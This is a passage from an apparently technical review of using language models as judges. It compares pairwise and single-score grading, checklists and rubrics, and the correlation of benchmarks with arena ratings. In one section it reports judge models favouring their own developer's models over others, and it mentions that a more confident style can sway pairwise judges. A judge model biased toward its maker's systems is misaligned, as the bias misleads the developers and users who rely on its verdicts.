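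The paper recommends averages where quality is easy to define and comparisons where it isn't, as with most generated text. Its data support the first recommendation well, but the second rests more on general argument, since even the paper's text comparisons used a fixed formula and known answers.

Discarding the size of a difference can still make sense if the judge measures that size badly, as Sood argues in *From Scores to Signs* (2026).

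### Why the results conflict

The studies seem to disagree about which format is more reliable. But most of their results fit the explanation that seeing two answers side by side makes a judge more sensitive to their differences, including those that don't matter.

| Real difference in quality | Difference in style | Single scores | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | None | Often tie | Usually picks the better answer |
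| None | Clear | Usually tie, correctly | Usually picks the favored style |
| Small | Favors the worse answer | Tie, or favor the better answer | Often picks the worse answer |
| Large | Any | Usually right | Usually right |

Landesberg's tied pairs mostly belong in the first row, and the equally good answers in Tripathi and colleagues' formatting test belong in the second. LLMBar was built to contain pairs from the third. The 2023 test contained many pairs from the last row, which helps explain why the formats looked so similar. Remeli and Hardt's result for echo also fits the table, because repetition affected the verdict only when the judge couldn't decide it by correctness.

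Coarse grades explain only part of the contrast between the formats. They produce ties, which hide both small real differences and small irrelevant ones. If ties were the whole explanation, expected scores should remove the contrast, since they rarely tie. But Jeong and colleagues used expected scores on both ordinary and misleading pairs, and comparisons were still better on the ordinary pairs and worse on the misleading ones. Seeing the other answer must also change how much weight the judge gives to each feature.

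Comparisons helped Remeli and Hardt's weak judge but badly misled GPT-3.5-Turbo on LLMBar. Both results make sense because a judge that can't tell whether an answer is correct has to rely more on how it looks. The better-looking of two ordinary answers is usually the better one, and a comparison makes the difference in looks easier to see. But relying on looks leads to the wrong choice when the answers are misleading.

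It is harder to say how often the case in each row occurs in practice. LLMBar contains only misleading pairs, and Tripathi and colleagues rewrote only answers that had lost, so neither shows how often comparisons go wrong on a normal benchmark. The flip rates from Tripathi and colleagues show how far a developer could exploit the pairwise format.

### Choosing a format

For ranking models that differ widely, single scores from a strong judge are usually good enough, and they cost less. Pairwise comparisons are worth the extra cost when the answers are close and come from similar models, such as two versions of the same model after slightly different training. Such answers are likely to be similar in style, so a visible difference between them is more likely to be real. The judge should still see each pair in both orders. For choosing the best of four or more answers, the evidence is too mixed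 to recommend comparisons without a trial.

Single scores are safer when the request has requirements that the judge can check in one answer, like a word limit or a list of facts to include. They also suit competitions whose entrants can adapt their style to the judge, because a more confident tone gains them less than in pairwise grading. An average score also reflects how bad a rare failure is, but a few very bad answers can have little effect on the average when there are a thousand good ones, so it makes sense to report the number of very low grades separately.

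The hybrid is most useful when the judge is a small, cheap model and the answers are close in quality but differ in style. It added almost nothing with a judge like GPT-4o. A developer can check which case applies by running both formats on a few hundred pairs with human verdicts, then rewriting some of the losing answers in a more confident tone and judging them again.

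## Do task-specific checklists improve the grades?

A checklist gives the judge the same standard for every answer to a prompt. Lin and colleagues wrote one for each WildBench prompt because even people find it hard to tell which of two answers is better. To reduce the influence of either model's preferences, they had both GPT-4-Turbo and Claude-3-Opus draft questions about the user's request, then combined the drafts into lists of 5 to 10 questions. People then checked that the questions were clear and relevant.

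Lin and colleagues published six of the questions for the G20 essay. The judge should check whether the essay

- has more than 1,200 words
- uses beautiful, poetic language and an extensive vocabulary
- includes a lot of data on the summit's economic effects
- covers the role of young people
- contains ancient Indian historical references
- has a clear and logical structure.

The user asked for everything on this list except clear structure, which the models added. None of the six questions is about whether the data are correct.

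### A guide or a sum

WildBench's checklist is only a guide, and the judge decides how much each item matters. In some other methods, the judge marks each item separately, and the score is then calculated with a formula. *AutoChecklist* (2026), a software library, converts the share of items passed into a grade from 1 to 5. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a benchmark of unsolved biomedical questions, gives each item a weight from 1 to 3.

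A sum is easier to audit, because you can see on which items an answer lost points. But it ignores anything not on the list, and it depends on the weights. Suppose essay A does everything well but has only 1,150 words. Essay B has 1,300 words and meets all six demands, but half of its statistics are false.

| Scoring rule | Essay A | Essay B |
|---|---|---|
| Six questions, equal weights | 5/6 = 83% | 6/6 = 100% |
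| Same six plus "Are the statistics correct?", equal weights | 6/7 = 86% | 6/7 = 86% |
| Same seven, with correctness counting three times | 8/9 = 89% | 6/9 = 67% |
| Same seven, all must pass | Fail | Fail |

Most readers would probably prefer essay A, but it wins only under the third rule. A judge that uses the list as a guide could take points off essay B for its false statistics, if it detects them, even if the list has no question about correctness.

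### WildBench's own test

Lin and colleagues removed the checklists from the judge's prompt and recalculated the correlation between WB-Score and arena ratings. Pearson's r fell from 0.925 with checklists to 0.905 without them.

This is weak evidence that checklists improve the grades. The paper's main table lists 0.940 for the same metric over all 14 models, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The correlation with checklists varies by 0.015 within one paper, nearly as much as the 0.020 gain from adding them.

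A gap of 0.02 is also small for so few models. If the test used the same 14 models, Fisher's method gives a 95% interval of 0.77 to 0.98 around 0.925. The gap is less uncertain than this interval suggests, because both versions graded the same models. But testing it properly would require each model's score without checklists, which the paper doesn't include.

The test also doesn't show whether checklists help with pairwise comparisons. It can't show whether they make grades on individual prompts more accurate either, because scattered errors largely cancel out in a model's average.

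### Eight judges and six kinds of checklist

*Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) compared model judges' verdicts on individual answers with human ones. The pairwise comparisons used 885 pairs from LLMBar, both ordinary and misleading. The single-score tests used 250 answers that three experts had graded from 1 to 5, taken from InFoBench, a set of instruction-following tasks.

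GPT-4o wrote the checklists in six ways. For example, one prompt told it to consider what a good answer might contain, another had it revise its first draft, and two others changed the number of questions. The judges were GPT-4o and seven open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They answered every question on the checklist before giving an overall verdict, so the checklist guided the verdict, as in WildBench. Each judge evaluated every case ten times.

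Furuhashi and colleagues suspected that checklists are useful only when a judge is unsure, so they also tried adding one only where the judge's ten verdicts without a checklist had been inconsistent. Eight judges and six kinds of checklist gave 48 combinations for each format. Adding checklists selectively brought a statistically significant improvement in 20 of the 48 combinations for pairwise comparison and in none for single scores.

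| Judge | Kinds of checklist with a significant improvement in comparisons, out of six |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 3 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0 |
| Ministral-8B | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 |

The benefit of checklists showed no clear pattern by model size. The 9-billion-parameter Gemma model improved with all six kinds of checklist, while the 27-billion-parameter version improved with none. No single way of writing checklists was best for every judge.

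In pairwise comparison, six of the eight judges did worst without a checklist, although the small models gained only slightly from having one. In single-score grading, every judge did worst with some kind of checklist, so a poorly chosen one can make single scores less accurate. The selective approach also takes more computation, because the judge has to grade each case several times to show which grades are uncertain.

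Furuhashi and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B as the judge and removed checklist questions one at a time to find out which did harm. In checklists that had moved the judge's verdicts away from human verdicts, removing a question helped in about 40% of cases, usually only slightly. They then read 204 of the most harmful questions and found 87% of them reasonable.

A reasonable checklist question can make a judge's grades worse if the judge answers it badly or gives it too much weight. The problem may also lie in the human grades, which is the explanation Furuhashi and colleagues emphasize. The reported correlation between InFoBench's experts was only 0.353 on the easier tasks and 0.519 on the harder ones, so a judge's grades could move away from the experts' average without getting worse.

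### Judges that agree with each other

Checklists can make judges' grades much more alike. In *OpenBioRQ*, judges first scored answers on a few abstract qualities, and the Spearman correlation between judges was 0.35. With a fixed list of five to eight specific criteria per question, it rose to 0.82. The paper leaves the comparison with human experts for later work, so it is unclear whether the grades also became more accurate.

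Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested whether clearer criteria bring judges' grades closer to human grades. They split the grading instructions of three datasets into 75 criteria and had five judges apply them to a sample of answers. Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote the criteria the judges disagreed on most, without seeing any human grades. As a control, it also rewrote an equal number of other criteria.

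Three of the judges were Claude models, and the other two were small models from OpenAI and Google. One dataset was SummEval, a collection of news summaries with expert ratings. The table shows agreement between the judges as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

| Grading instructions for SummEval | Alpha between judges | Kendall's tau with experts |
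|---|---|---|
| Original text | 0.577 | 0.501 |
| Split into a list of criteria | 0.556 | 0.480 |
| List with the disputed criteria rewritten | 0.646 | 0.494 |
| List with other criteria rewritten | 0.572 | 0.516 |

Rewriting the disputed criteria raised alpha by 0.069 compared with the original text (95% interval 0.046 to 0.092). Agreement with the experts changed by −0.007 (95% interval −0.037 to 0.021), so a small gain in that agreement is possible but a large one is unlikely. Merely splitting the text into a list didn't help either.

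This is probably because a model can remove an ambiguity without knowing what the experts meant. Suppose a criterion says that a summary should contain only important information, and judges disagree about whether quotations count as important. If a model rewrites the criterion to exclude quotations, the judges will agree. But if the experts considered quotations important, the judges will now agree on grades that differ from the experts'.

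On the other two datasets, medical conversations and casual dialogues, neither kind of agreement clearly improved. The medical result is weak evidence because the rewritten criteria applied to only 15% of the test cases. All these criteria were also general, shared by many answers, and they leave much more room for interpretation than a question about whether an essay has more than 1,200 words.

Han and Kim also found that negatively worded criteria can cause grading errors. One medical criterion is met only if the answer contains no follow-up questions. In a preliminary check, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that an answer should fail because it contained such questions, but then marked the criterion as met. The checklist prompts of Furuhashi and colleagues reduce this risk by requiring questions where "yes" always means the answer did well.

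### Questions that fail good answers

In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) show that grades can depend heavily on what a checklist demands. They built reports on security weaknesses in 12 invented cloud systems. Because they had planted the weaknesses, they knew which reports were correct and complete. The judge answered yes or no to each checklist question, and a report passed only if every answer was yes.

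With six hand-written questions per system, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 96% of the 24 correct reports and failed all 48 flawed ones. With 12 questions written by Claude Opus 5.5, it again failed every flawed report, but it passed only 4% of the correct ones. Using a different Claude model as the judge changed these figures by only a few points.

Most of the harmful questions checked for things the task didn't require, such as a recommendation to disable anonymous access. But even small errors add up when a report must pass every question. If each of ten questions wrongly fails 5% of correct reports, and these errors are independent, only about 60% (0.95¹⁰) of correct reports pass. With another set of generated questions, allowing one "no" raised the share of correct reports that passed from 6% to 69%.

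To find out which questions are responsible, Asgari and colleagues used the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a result among the players who produced it, in this case the questions. If a report fails on k questions and all the questions are added to an empty checklist in random order, the verdict changes from pass to fail when the first of those k is added. Each of the k is equally likely to be first, so each gets a share of 1/k. The share counts as credit if the report was flawed and as blame if it was correct.

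Their example has four questions, A to D:

| Report | Questions it failed | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| 1, flawed | A | A: 1 credit |
| 2, flawed | A, B | A and B: ½ credit each |
| 3, flawed | B, C, D | B, C and D: ⅓ credit each |
| 4, correct | D | D: 1 blame |

Question A has the most credit, 1.5, and removing it would let report 1 pass. Question D has a credit of ⅓ and a blame of 1. Removing it would let the correct report 4 pass, while report 3 would still fail on B and C. But the shares depend on the other questions. If B and C were already removed, removing D would let the flawed report 3 pass too.

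On a larger set with 36 correct reports, the hand-written questions wrongly failed one and a first draft of generated questions wrongly failed 34. After Opus had reviewed the hand-written questions four times, the share of correct reports that passed fell from 97% to 6% in one run and 11% in another, mainly because Opus had added demands for advice on fixing the problems. Showing Opus 36 reports with the right verdicts improved the generated checklist. After one revision, it passed 81% to 83% of correct reports, up from 6%, and still caught the flawed ones.

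WildBench's reviewers checked whether the checklist questions were clear and relevant, but a question can be both and still demand something the user doesn't need. That is a reason to test checklists on graded answers as well as reading them.

The security reports are artificial, but Asgari and colleagues found a similar effect with human verdicts. They used 160 answers and summaries from RAGTruth, a dataset in which people marked statements that the source text doesn't support. Half of the responses were faithful to their source.

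| Instructions to the judge | Faithful responses passed | Unfaithful responses caught |
|---|---|---|
| No checklist | 81% | 88% |
| Ten questions, all must pass | 41% | 95% |
| Same ten questions as one paragraph, with one overall verdict | 75% | Not given |

The ten questions were general and applied to the whole dataset, and one of them ruled out conclusions that went beyond the source. The human annotators accepted light inference, which is often necessary when an answer combines several passages. When the judge read the same questions as a paragraph, it didn't fail an otherwise faithful response over one borderline inference. This supports WildBench's choice to use the checklist as a guide. However, all the judges were Claude models, and requiring a response to pass every question is much stricter than adding up points.

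### Lawyers with point lists

*JudgmentBench*, a study led by Stanford University researchers with the data company Snorkel AI and the legal AI company Harvey, compared marking criteria one by one with pairwise preferences. Its 30 tasks resemble the work of large law firms, such as drafting an email to a client about a merger. Each task has a rubric written by legal experts, a list of 2 to 26 criteria that add points for strengths such as covering a relevant clause and subtract them for errors or irrelevant material.

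Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the documents for the lawyers to assess. Its prompt set the quality of the analysis to "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" on six dimensions, including precision, completeness and nuance. The study uses these three levels as its reference order, which therefore reflects the researchers' instructions to the model rather than an independent assessment of each document.

The 51 lawyers had a median of ten years' experience. For each task, a lawyer either used the rubric to score three documents, one per level, or compared the documents in pairs without it. This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 preferences. For every task, the researchers averaged the rubric scores at each level, fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the preferences, and measured how well each method recovered the reference order. GPT-5.4 then did the same assessments.

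| Assessor and method | Mean Spearman correlation with the reference order | Single judgments in the reference order |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers, comparisons | 0.908 | 66.9% |
| Lawyers, rubrics | 0.150 | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.4, comparisons | 0.421 | 59.9% |
| GPT-5.4, rubrics | −0.250 | 42.7% |

The gap between 0.908 and 0.150 overstates the difference for a single judgment. With only three levels, the Spearman correlation for a task without ties can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, so a single swap changes it by at least 0.5. Pooling verdicts also makes the comparisons more accurate. Each pair of levels had an average of 17 verdicts per task, and if each verdict is independently right 67% of the time, the majority is right about 93% of the time. Pooling rubric scores helps much less if the criteria don't favor the better document.

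The lawyers' comparisons were also faster, taking a median of 1.9 minutes, compared with 4.7 for a rubric score. All eight judge models followed the reference order more often with comparisons than with rubrics. Claude Opus 4.8 followed it 89.0% of the time with comparisons and 46.5% with rubrics, although an earlier Opus model wrote the documents, which may make the levels easier for it to recognize.

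Most of the criteria didn't distinguish between the levels. The lawyers gave two documents the same mark on a criterion in about three-quarters of comparisons. In a sample of 84 criteria, 80% concerned one of the six dimensions, mostly completeness. An excellent document that handled ambiguity better than a good one might therefore have gained no points for it.

GPT-5.4's average scores show how a sum can reverse an order:

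| Level | Points earned | Points deducted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate | 9.4 | 1.9 | 7.5 |
| Good | 9.9 | 2.3 | 7.6 |
| Excellent | 10.3 | 3.0 | 7.3 |

The excellent documents earned the most points but also lost the most, and ended up last. Without the deductions, GPT-5.4 scored excellent documents above intermediate ones in 83% of tasks, compared with 37% with them. The deductions may still have been correct, because the excellent documents were typically about twice as long as the intermediate ones and so had more room for errors. Removing the deductions made little difference to the lawyers' scores.

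Length is also a problem for the comparisons. The higher-level document was longer in 99.3% of pairs, so always choosing the longer document would have done much better than the lawyers. In a follow-up, the researchers generated new versions of the weaker documents that were longer than the excellent ones, and 12 of the lawyers judged 300 of these pairs. The excellent document won 70.3% of the original comparisons but only 43.7% of the new ones.

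If being longer helps the excellent document as much as being shorter hurts it, and nothing else changed, the whole drop comes from losing a 13.3-point length advantage and gaining an equal disadvantage. About two-thirds of the document's original 20.3-point lead over chance would then be related to length. The remaining 7 points imply that it would win 57% of the time against a document of equal length, much closer to the 54.2% for rubrics. Some of the effect of length may still reflect quality, since a longer legal analysis can cover more exceptions.

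The result is therefore good evidence that these rubrics were poor at detecting this kind of difference, but weaker evidence that comparisons measured legal quality well. It also can't show whether the rubrics made single scores worse, because the lawyers never scored documents without a rubric.

### When to use a checklist

A checklist is most useful for explicit requests that the judge can check in the answer. Furuhashi and colleagues examined 89 of the checklist questions that had brought the judge's grades closer to human grades, and 57% restated something the user had explicitly asked for.

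Checklists are particularly good at revealing omissions. In tests by Asgari and colleagues, Sonnet without a checklist passed every security report that had missed a planted weakness, because its instructions didn't mention completeness. With the hand-written questions, it caught all of them. For the G20 essay, the questions about young people and Indian history could help in the same way. The question about poetic language is less likely to help, because the judge must still decide what counts as poetic.

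Adding up separate marks makes sense when the checklist covers nearly everything that matters and the weights reflect each item's importance. When important qualities are hard to list in advance, as in legal analysis or a poetic essay, using the checklist to guide an overall grade or a comparison is safer.

Before using a new checklist, a developer can try it on answers that people have already judged and count separately how many good answers fail and how many bad ones pass. Overall accuracy can be misleading. The generated security checklist that passed only 6% of correct reports would still be 89% accurate on a test set in which nine out of ten reports are flawed.

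## What do the high correlations with arena ratings show?

A high correlation with arena ratings shows that a judge put a particular set of models in roughly the same order as human voters did. The evidence is much weaker for two further conclusions that people often draw from it: that one benchmark is better than another, and that the judge's individual verdicts are right.

WildBench's 2024 results are a good test case because Lin and colleagues published the underlying scores. They compared five metrics with arena ratings from 20 May 2024, which were based on votes on hard English prompts. Fourteen models had results on every metric. Lin and colleagues focused on the six with the highest ratings, because future models are likely to compete with those.

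| Metric | Pearson, top 6 | 95% interval, top 6 | Pearson, all 14 | Spearman, all 14 | Kendall, all 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WB-Reward (pairwise) | 0.984 | 0.86 to 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.978 | 0.912 |
| WB-Score (single score) | 0.955 | 0.64 to 0.995 | 0.940 | 0.943 | 0.846 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.909 | 0.37 to 0.99 | 0.925 | 0.965 | 0.890 |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 0.892 | 0.29 to 0.99 | 0.951 | 0.924 | 0.818 |
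| AlpacaEval, plain | 0.865 | 0.18 to 0.99 | 0.952 | 0.960 | 0.868 |
| Average answer length | 0.472 | −0.55 to 0.93 | 0.554 | 0.376 | Not given |

For the top six models, both WildBench metrics correlate better with arena ratings than the older benchmarks do, and this is the result in the paper's abstract. With all 14 models, both versions of AlpacaEval have a higher Pearson's r than WB-Score, and Arena-Hard is higher than WB-Score on the two rank correlations. WB-Reward is still first on every measure, but sometimes by very little. Of the 91 possible pairs of models, WB-Reward puts 87 in the same order as the arena, compared with 86 for Arena-Hard and 84 for WB-Score.

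Arena-Hard's lower Pearson correlation for the 14 models comes mostly from its scale. Its scores are win rates against an anchor, and near 0% a small difference in win rate means a large difference in strength. Gemma-2B wins 3.0% of its comparisons and Llama-2-7B wins 4.6%, a gap of about 77 Elo points. Converting all 14 win rates to the Elo scale raises Arena-Hard's correlation from 0.925 to 0.971, almost the same as WB-Reward's 0.973. The conversion doesn't help for the top six models, where the correlation stays at about 0.90.

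The last row gives average answer length as a baseline, since it involves no judging. Its correlation with the ratings of the 14 models is still 0.55. When models differ this much, even a crude measure will correlate somewhat with arena ratings.

Researchers still validate benchmarks this way. *Decentralized Arena* (2026), in which 66 models judge each other, reports a correlation of up to 97% with human judgments.

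### Who came sixth?

With only six models, the correlations depend heavily on which model is sixth. Llama-3-8B had an arena rating of 1144 and Qwen1.5-72B had 1143. A one-point lead means winning 50.1% of decisive votes, so the two were practically tied. Recalculating the correlations from the published scores, with Qwen in place of Llama or with both included, shows how much this choice matters.

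| Metric | Llama-3-8B sixth, as published | Qwen1.5-72B sixth | Both, top seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| WB-Reward | 0.985 | 0.896 | 0.915 |
| WB-Score | 0.955 | 0.913 | 0.862 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.909 | 0.857 | 0.888 |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 0.892 | 0.721 | 0.788 |
| AlpacaEval, plain | 0.865 | 0.796 | 0.822 |

With Qwen in sixth place, WB-Score comes first and WB-Reward second. With both models, WB-Reward is first again, but WB-Score falls behind Arena-Hard. WB-Reward drops so far because it places Qwen 15 points above Mistral-Large, while the arena rates Qwen 15 points below. (The published 0.984 for WB-Reward becomes 0.985 here because the scores in the paper are rounded.)

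Every metric does worse when Qwen is included, so the published top six was a lucky choice for all five.

WB-Reward and Arena-Hard scored the same models, so, as in the checklist test, checking whether their intervals overlap (they do) isn't the right way to test the difference between them. Williams' test accounts for the shared models by also using the correlation between the two metrics, which is 0.87 on the top six. The test gives a p-value of about 0.18 for those six, meaning that if the two metrics tracked the arena equally well, a gap this large would appear about 18% of the time. With all 14 models, the p-value is about 0.10, so neither result meets the usual threshold of 0.05.

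WildBench also had a small advantage over the other benchmarks, because Lin and colleagues tried five settings for WB-Reward's length penalty and recommended the one with the highest correlation with human judgments. This choice makes the correlation look better than it would on new models, but only slightly, since the correlations with and without the penalty are nearly the same.

### Different models, different votes

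A benchmark's correlation with arena ratings varies from study to study. In *Auto-Arena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), one model writes questions, two others debate the answers, and a committee of five judge models discusses the debate and votes on the winner. The resulting ranking of nine models had a Spearman correlation of 0.917 with arena ratings. According to the paper, this beat the best earlier benchmark, Arena-Hard, which had a correlation of 0.857. But Arena-Hard's correlation was much higher in other studies.

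| Study | Models | Arena votes | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 20 | English, April 2024 | 0.932 | 0.919 | 0.899 |
| Li and colleagues | 20 | Hard English prompts, style control | 0.949 | 0.881 | 0.907 |
| Lin and colleagues | 14 | Hard English prompts, May 2024 | 0.965 | 0.924 | Not given |
| Zhao and colleagues | Up to 9 | English, 2024 | 0.857 | 0.821 | 0.829 |

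The first two rows use the same 20 models and judge verdicts but different human votes. That difference alone put MT-Bench ahead of AlpacaEval.

The benchmarks in the last row may not have ranked the same models. With nine models and no ties, the formula for Spearman's rho becomes 1 − Σd²/120, and Σd² is always even. A sum of 16 gives 0.867 and a sum of 18 gives 0.850, so nine models can't produce Arena-Hard's 0.857. That value is possible with seven models and a sum of 8, or eight models and a sum of 12. MT-Bench's 0.829 fits six models, and AlpacaEval's 0.821 fits seven. Some of the nine models probably had no published results on the older benchmarks, in which case the six-point lead compares rankings of different sets of models.

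Small differences in rank correlation also reflect few changes in order. Swapping two neighbors in a perfect ranking of nine models lowers rho by 0.017. When Zhao and colleagues removed the debates, the correlation fell from 0.917 to 0.867, the equivalent of three such swaps. Without the committee's discussion, it fell to 0.883, the equivalent of two. These results are weak evidence that debates and discussions help, though they may well do so.

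The choice of judge can affect the correlation more than the choice of votes. Li and colleagues graded Arena-Hard's answers with four judges and compared each ranking with the same arena ratings. The Spearman correlation was 0.952 with Gemini 1.5 Pro, 0.932 with GPT-4-Turbo, 0.770 with Claude 3 Opus and 0.705 with Llama-3-70B. Changing the prompts, judge, models or votes can therefore change the correlation.

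### Which models can a benchmark tell apart?

A correlation treats each model's score as exact. A model that scores 60 counts as ranking above one that scores 59, even if another sample of prompts could easily have reversed their order. Li and colleagues therefore introduced two measures that use confidence intervals.

They estimate these intervals by bootstrapping. They draw many random samples, with replacement, from the benchmark's own verdicts and recalculate the scores for each sample. A model's interval is the middle 95% of its recalculated scores.

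**Separability** is the share of model pairs whose intervals don't overlap. If one model's interval runs from 58 to 62 and another's from 53 to 57, the benchmark separates them.

**Confidence agreement** compares the benchmark with the arena by averaging a score over all pairs of models. A pair scores +1 if the benchmark and the arena both separate the two models and put them in the same order, −1 if both separate them but put them in opposite orders, and 0 if either one can't separate them.

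| | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation | 0.932 | 0.919 | 0.899 |
| Separability | 87.4% | 83.2% | 22.6% |
| Confidence agreement | 90.9% | 82.5% | 26.6% |

The three benchmarks have similar Spearman correlations, but MT-Bench separates only 43 of the 190 model pairs, while Arena-Hard separates 166. MT-Bench has only 80 questions, and strong models all score near the top of its scale. It ranked the 20 models mostly in the right order, but a developer comparing two similar models with it usually could not have told which was better.

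Under the published definition, every pair the benchmark fails to separate counts as 0, so confidence agreement can't be higher than separability. But it is higher than separability for Arena-Hard and MT-Bench, probably because Li and colleagues averaged only over the pairs that the arena separates.

Separability is also a strict standard. Suppose two models score 60 and 55, each with a margin of error of 3 points. Their intervals overlap between 57 and 58, but if the errors are independent, the 5-point difference is still statistically significant (p is about 0.02). The evidence is often stronger than this, because both models answer the same prompts and comparing them directly cancels out some of the noise.

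A benchmark can separate models confidently and still put them in a different order from the arena's. *Constructing Domain-Specific Evaluation Sets for LLM-as-a-judge* (Raju, Jain and colleagues, 2024) ranks ten models with a new benchmark of 1,573 prompts. The arena separated all 45 pairs of these models. With GPT-4o as the judge, the benchmark separated 38 pairs, all in the arena's order. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, it also separated 38, but confidence agreement fell from 84% to 67%. By the metric's definition, this means that 34 pairs were in the arena's order and four were in the opposite order.

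Raju and colleagues also calculated these measures for Arena-Hard on their ten models, using arena ratings from July 2024. Its separability was 80% and its confidence agreement was 75.5%. This means that Arena-Hard separated 36 of the 45 pairs of models, all but one in the same order as the arena ratings, and did not separate the other nine.

More prompts would narrow the intervals and settle many undecided pairs, but the four reversed pairs in the Llama ranking would probably stay reversed, and the narrower intervals would make the wrong order look more certain.

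### How unreliable verdicts can give a good ranking

Judge models often disagree with individual voters. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) combined the verdicts of 17 judges on pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena. The majority verdict differed from the human vote on 34% of pairs.

A judge with that success rate can still rank models well. Suppose people prefer model A to model B on 60% of prompts, and a judge matches each vote with a probability of 66%, whichever model won it. A wins a judged comparison either when people preferred A and the judge agrees, or when people preferred B and the judge disagrees:

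$$0.60 \times 0.66 + 0.40 \times 0.34 = 0.532$$

A's win rate falls from 60% to 53.2%, but A is still ahead. In general, if people prefer A at a rate of w and the judge matches votes at a rate of a, A's judged win rate is

$$w' = \tfrac{1}{2} + (2a - 1)\left(w - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

If the judge is right 66% of the time (a = 66%), every lead shrinks to 32% of its original size. Because all leads shrink by the same factor, the order of the models stays the same as long as the judge is right more than half the time. Model A's smaller lead is harder to detect, but with 500 prompts, it still comes out ahead about 92% of the time.

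If the judge also has a steady bias towards B that moves five of every 100 verdicts from A to B, A's judged win rate falls to 48.2% and B is ahead.

| Prompts | Chance of the right order, random errors only | Chance of the right order, with the bias |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 74% | 36% |
| 500 | 92% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 98% | 13% |
| 2,000 | 99.8% | 5% |

Adding prompts makes the unbiased judge more reliable, but it also makes the biased judge repeat the same error more consistently. The bias would reverse the order of any two models less than about 112 Elo points apart. Models further apart than that would stay in the right order, so a badly biased benchmark can still correlate well with the arena when its models differ widely.

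An appendix to *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark for models that work with data tables, gives a mathematical description of the case without bias. When two independent benchmarks are the same size, the expected disagreement between their rankings falls exponentially as both grow. The rate depends on the pair of models that is hardest to tell apart.

Single scores can rank models in the wrong order even if the judge treats every model alike. Suppose that bad, fair and good answers are really worth 1, 2 and 3 points, and the judge scores bad and good answers correctly but gives fair answers an average of 2.8. Model A writes 40% bad answers and 60% good ones, so its true average and the judge's average are both 2.2. Model B writes only fair answers, so its true average is 2.0, but the judge gives it 2.8 and ranks it first.

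This can't happen if answers are only bad or good. As long as the judge grades good answers higher on average, the model with more of them gets the higher score. According to the theoretical analysis in *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025), knowing that a judge behaves the same way towards all models is enough to identify the right ranking with two levels of quality, but not with three or more.

### Are real errors random?

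Real judges' disagreements with voters are only partly random. Ba and colleagues tried to predict which majority verdicts would differ from the human vote, without looking at the votes. Their risk score rises when the judges disagree or are unsure, when a judge's confidence doesn't fit the other judges' verdicts, and when verdicts change with the order of the answers. In the half of the pairs with the lowest risk scores, the majority still differed from the human vote 19.5% of the time. In one example, every judge chose the answer the voter had rejected.

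Such cases can mean that the judges share a bias or that the voter made an unusual choice. Voters probably account for much of the disagreement. On multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which have known answers, the majority was wrong 23% of the time overall but only 6% in the low-risk half.

Arena reports that the text reward model behind its AutoEvals, which scores each answer alone, predicts human preferences 8–10% more accurately than general-purpose judges such as GPT-5.

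In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) measured agreement with voters and ranking quality on the same data. Five judges compared the answers from 4,000 arena battles between nine models from 2025. The judges saw the same prompts and answers as the voters, so a different mix of prompts can't explain any disagreement.

The table shows Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The judge in the 66% example would have a kappa of about 0.3. The last column covers the 23 pairs of models where voters preferred one model at least 60% of the time. It counts the pairs for which the judge didn't reliably reproduce that preference at any sample size tested, up to 100 verdicts.

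| Judge | Kappa with votes | Kendall's tau with the human ranking | Pairs not reproduced, out of 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.302 | 0.889 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.266 | 0.889 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.217 | 0.667 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.202 | 0.667 | 8 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.052 | 0.167 | 16 |

Averaging worked well for the first two judges. Their agreement with individual votes was low, but they put 34 of the 36 pairs of models in the same order as the voters. With only 25 verdicts per pair, they reproduced the voters' preference on 22 of the 23 clear pairs, while 25 human votes per pair gave a reliable preference on only 15.

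Sonnet and Opus had only slightly lower kappas, yet they got six of the 36 pairs in the wrong order. Han and Kim point out that with just nine models, random errors alone could explain a tau this low. But a breakdown by company shows that many of the errors weren't random. Opus favored Anthropic's models over other companies' models by 10 percentage points more than voters did, and Luna by 24.5. Voters ranked Claude Opus 4 seventh of the nine models, while the Opus and Sonnet judges both ranked it fourth.

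These correlations don't show that the voters were right. Opus and Sonnet may give more weight to correctness than a casual voter does. Luna ran with reasoning turned off, which may also have affected its result.

Comparing the judges with each other wouldn't have revealed every mistake. Haiku and Flash-Lite come from different companies, but each got only one clear pair wrong, and it was the same pair. A majority vote of all five judges had a tau of 0.778, lower than Haiku or Flash-Lite alone.

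### Bias towards particular models

*JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024), the largest test of judges as rankers, collected 63 models' answers to Arena-Hard's 500 prompts. It scored the answers with 48 judge set-ups: eight reward models, and ten language models, each with four kinds of prompt. It then compared the resulting rankings with arena ratings for hard English prompts. The best set-up, Qwen2.5-72B grading single answers from "very bad" to "very good", had a tau of 0.83, so it put about 92% of pairs of models in the same order as the arena.

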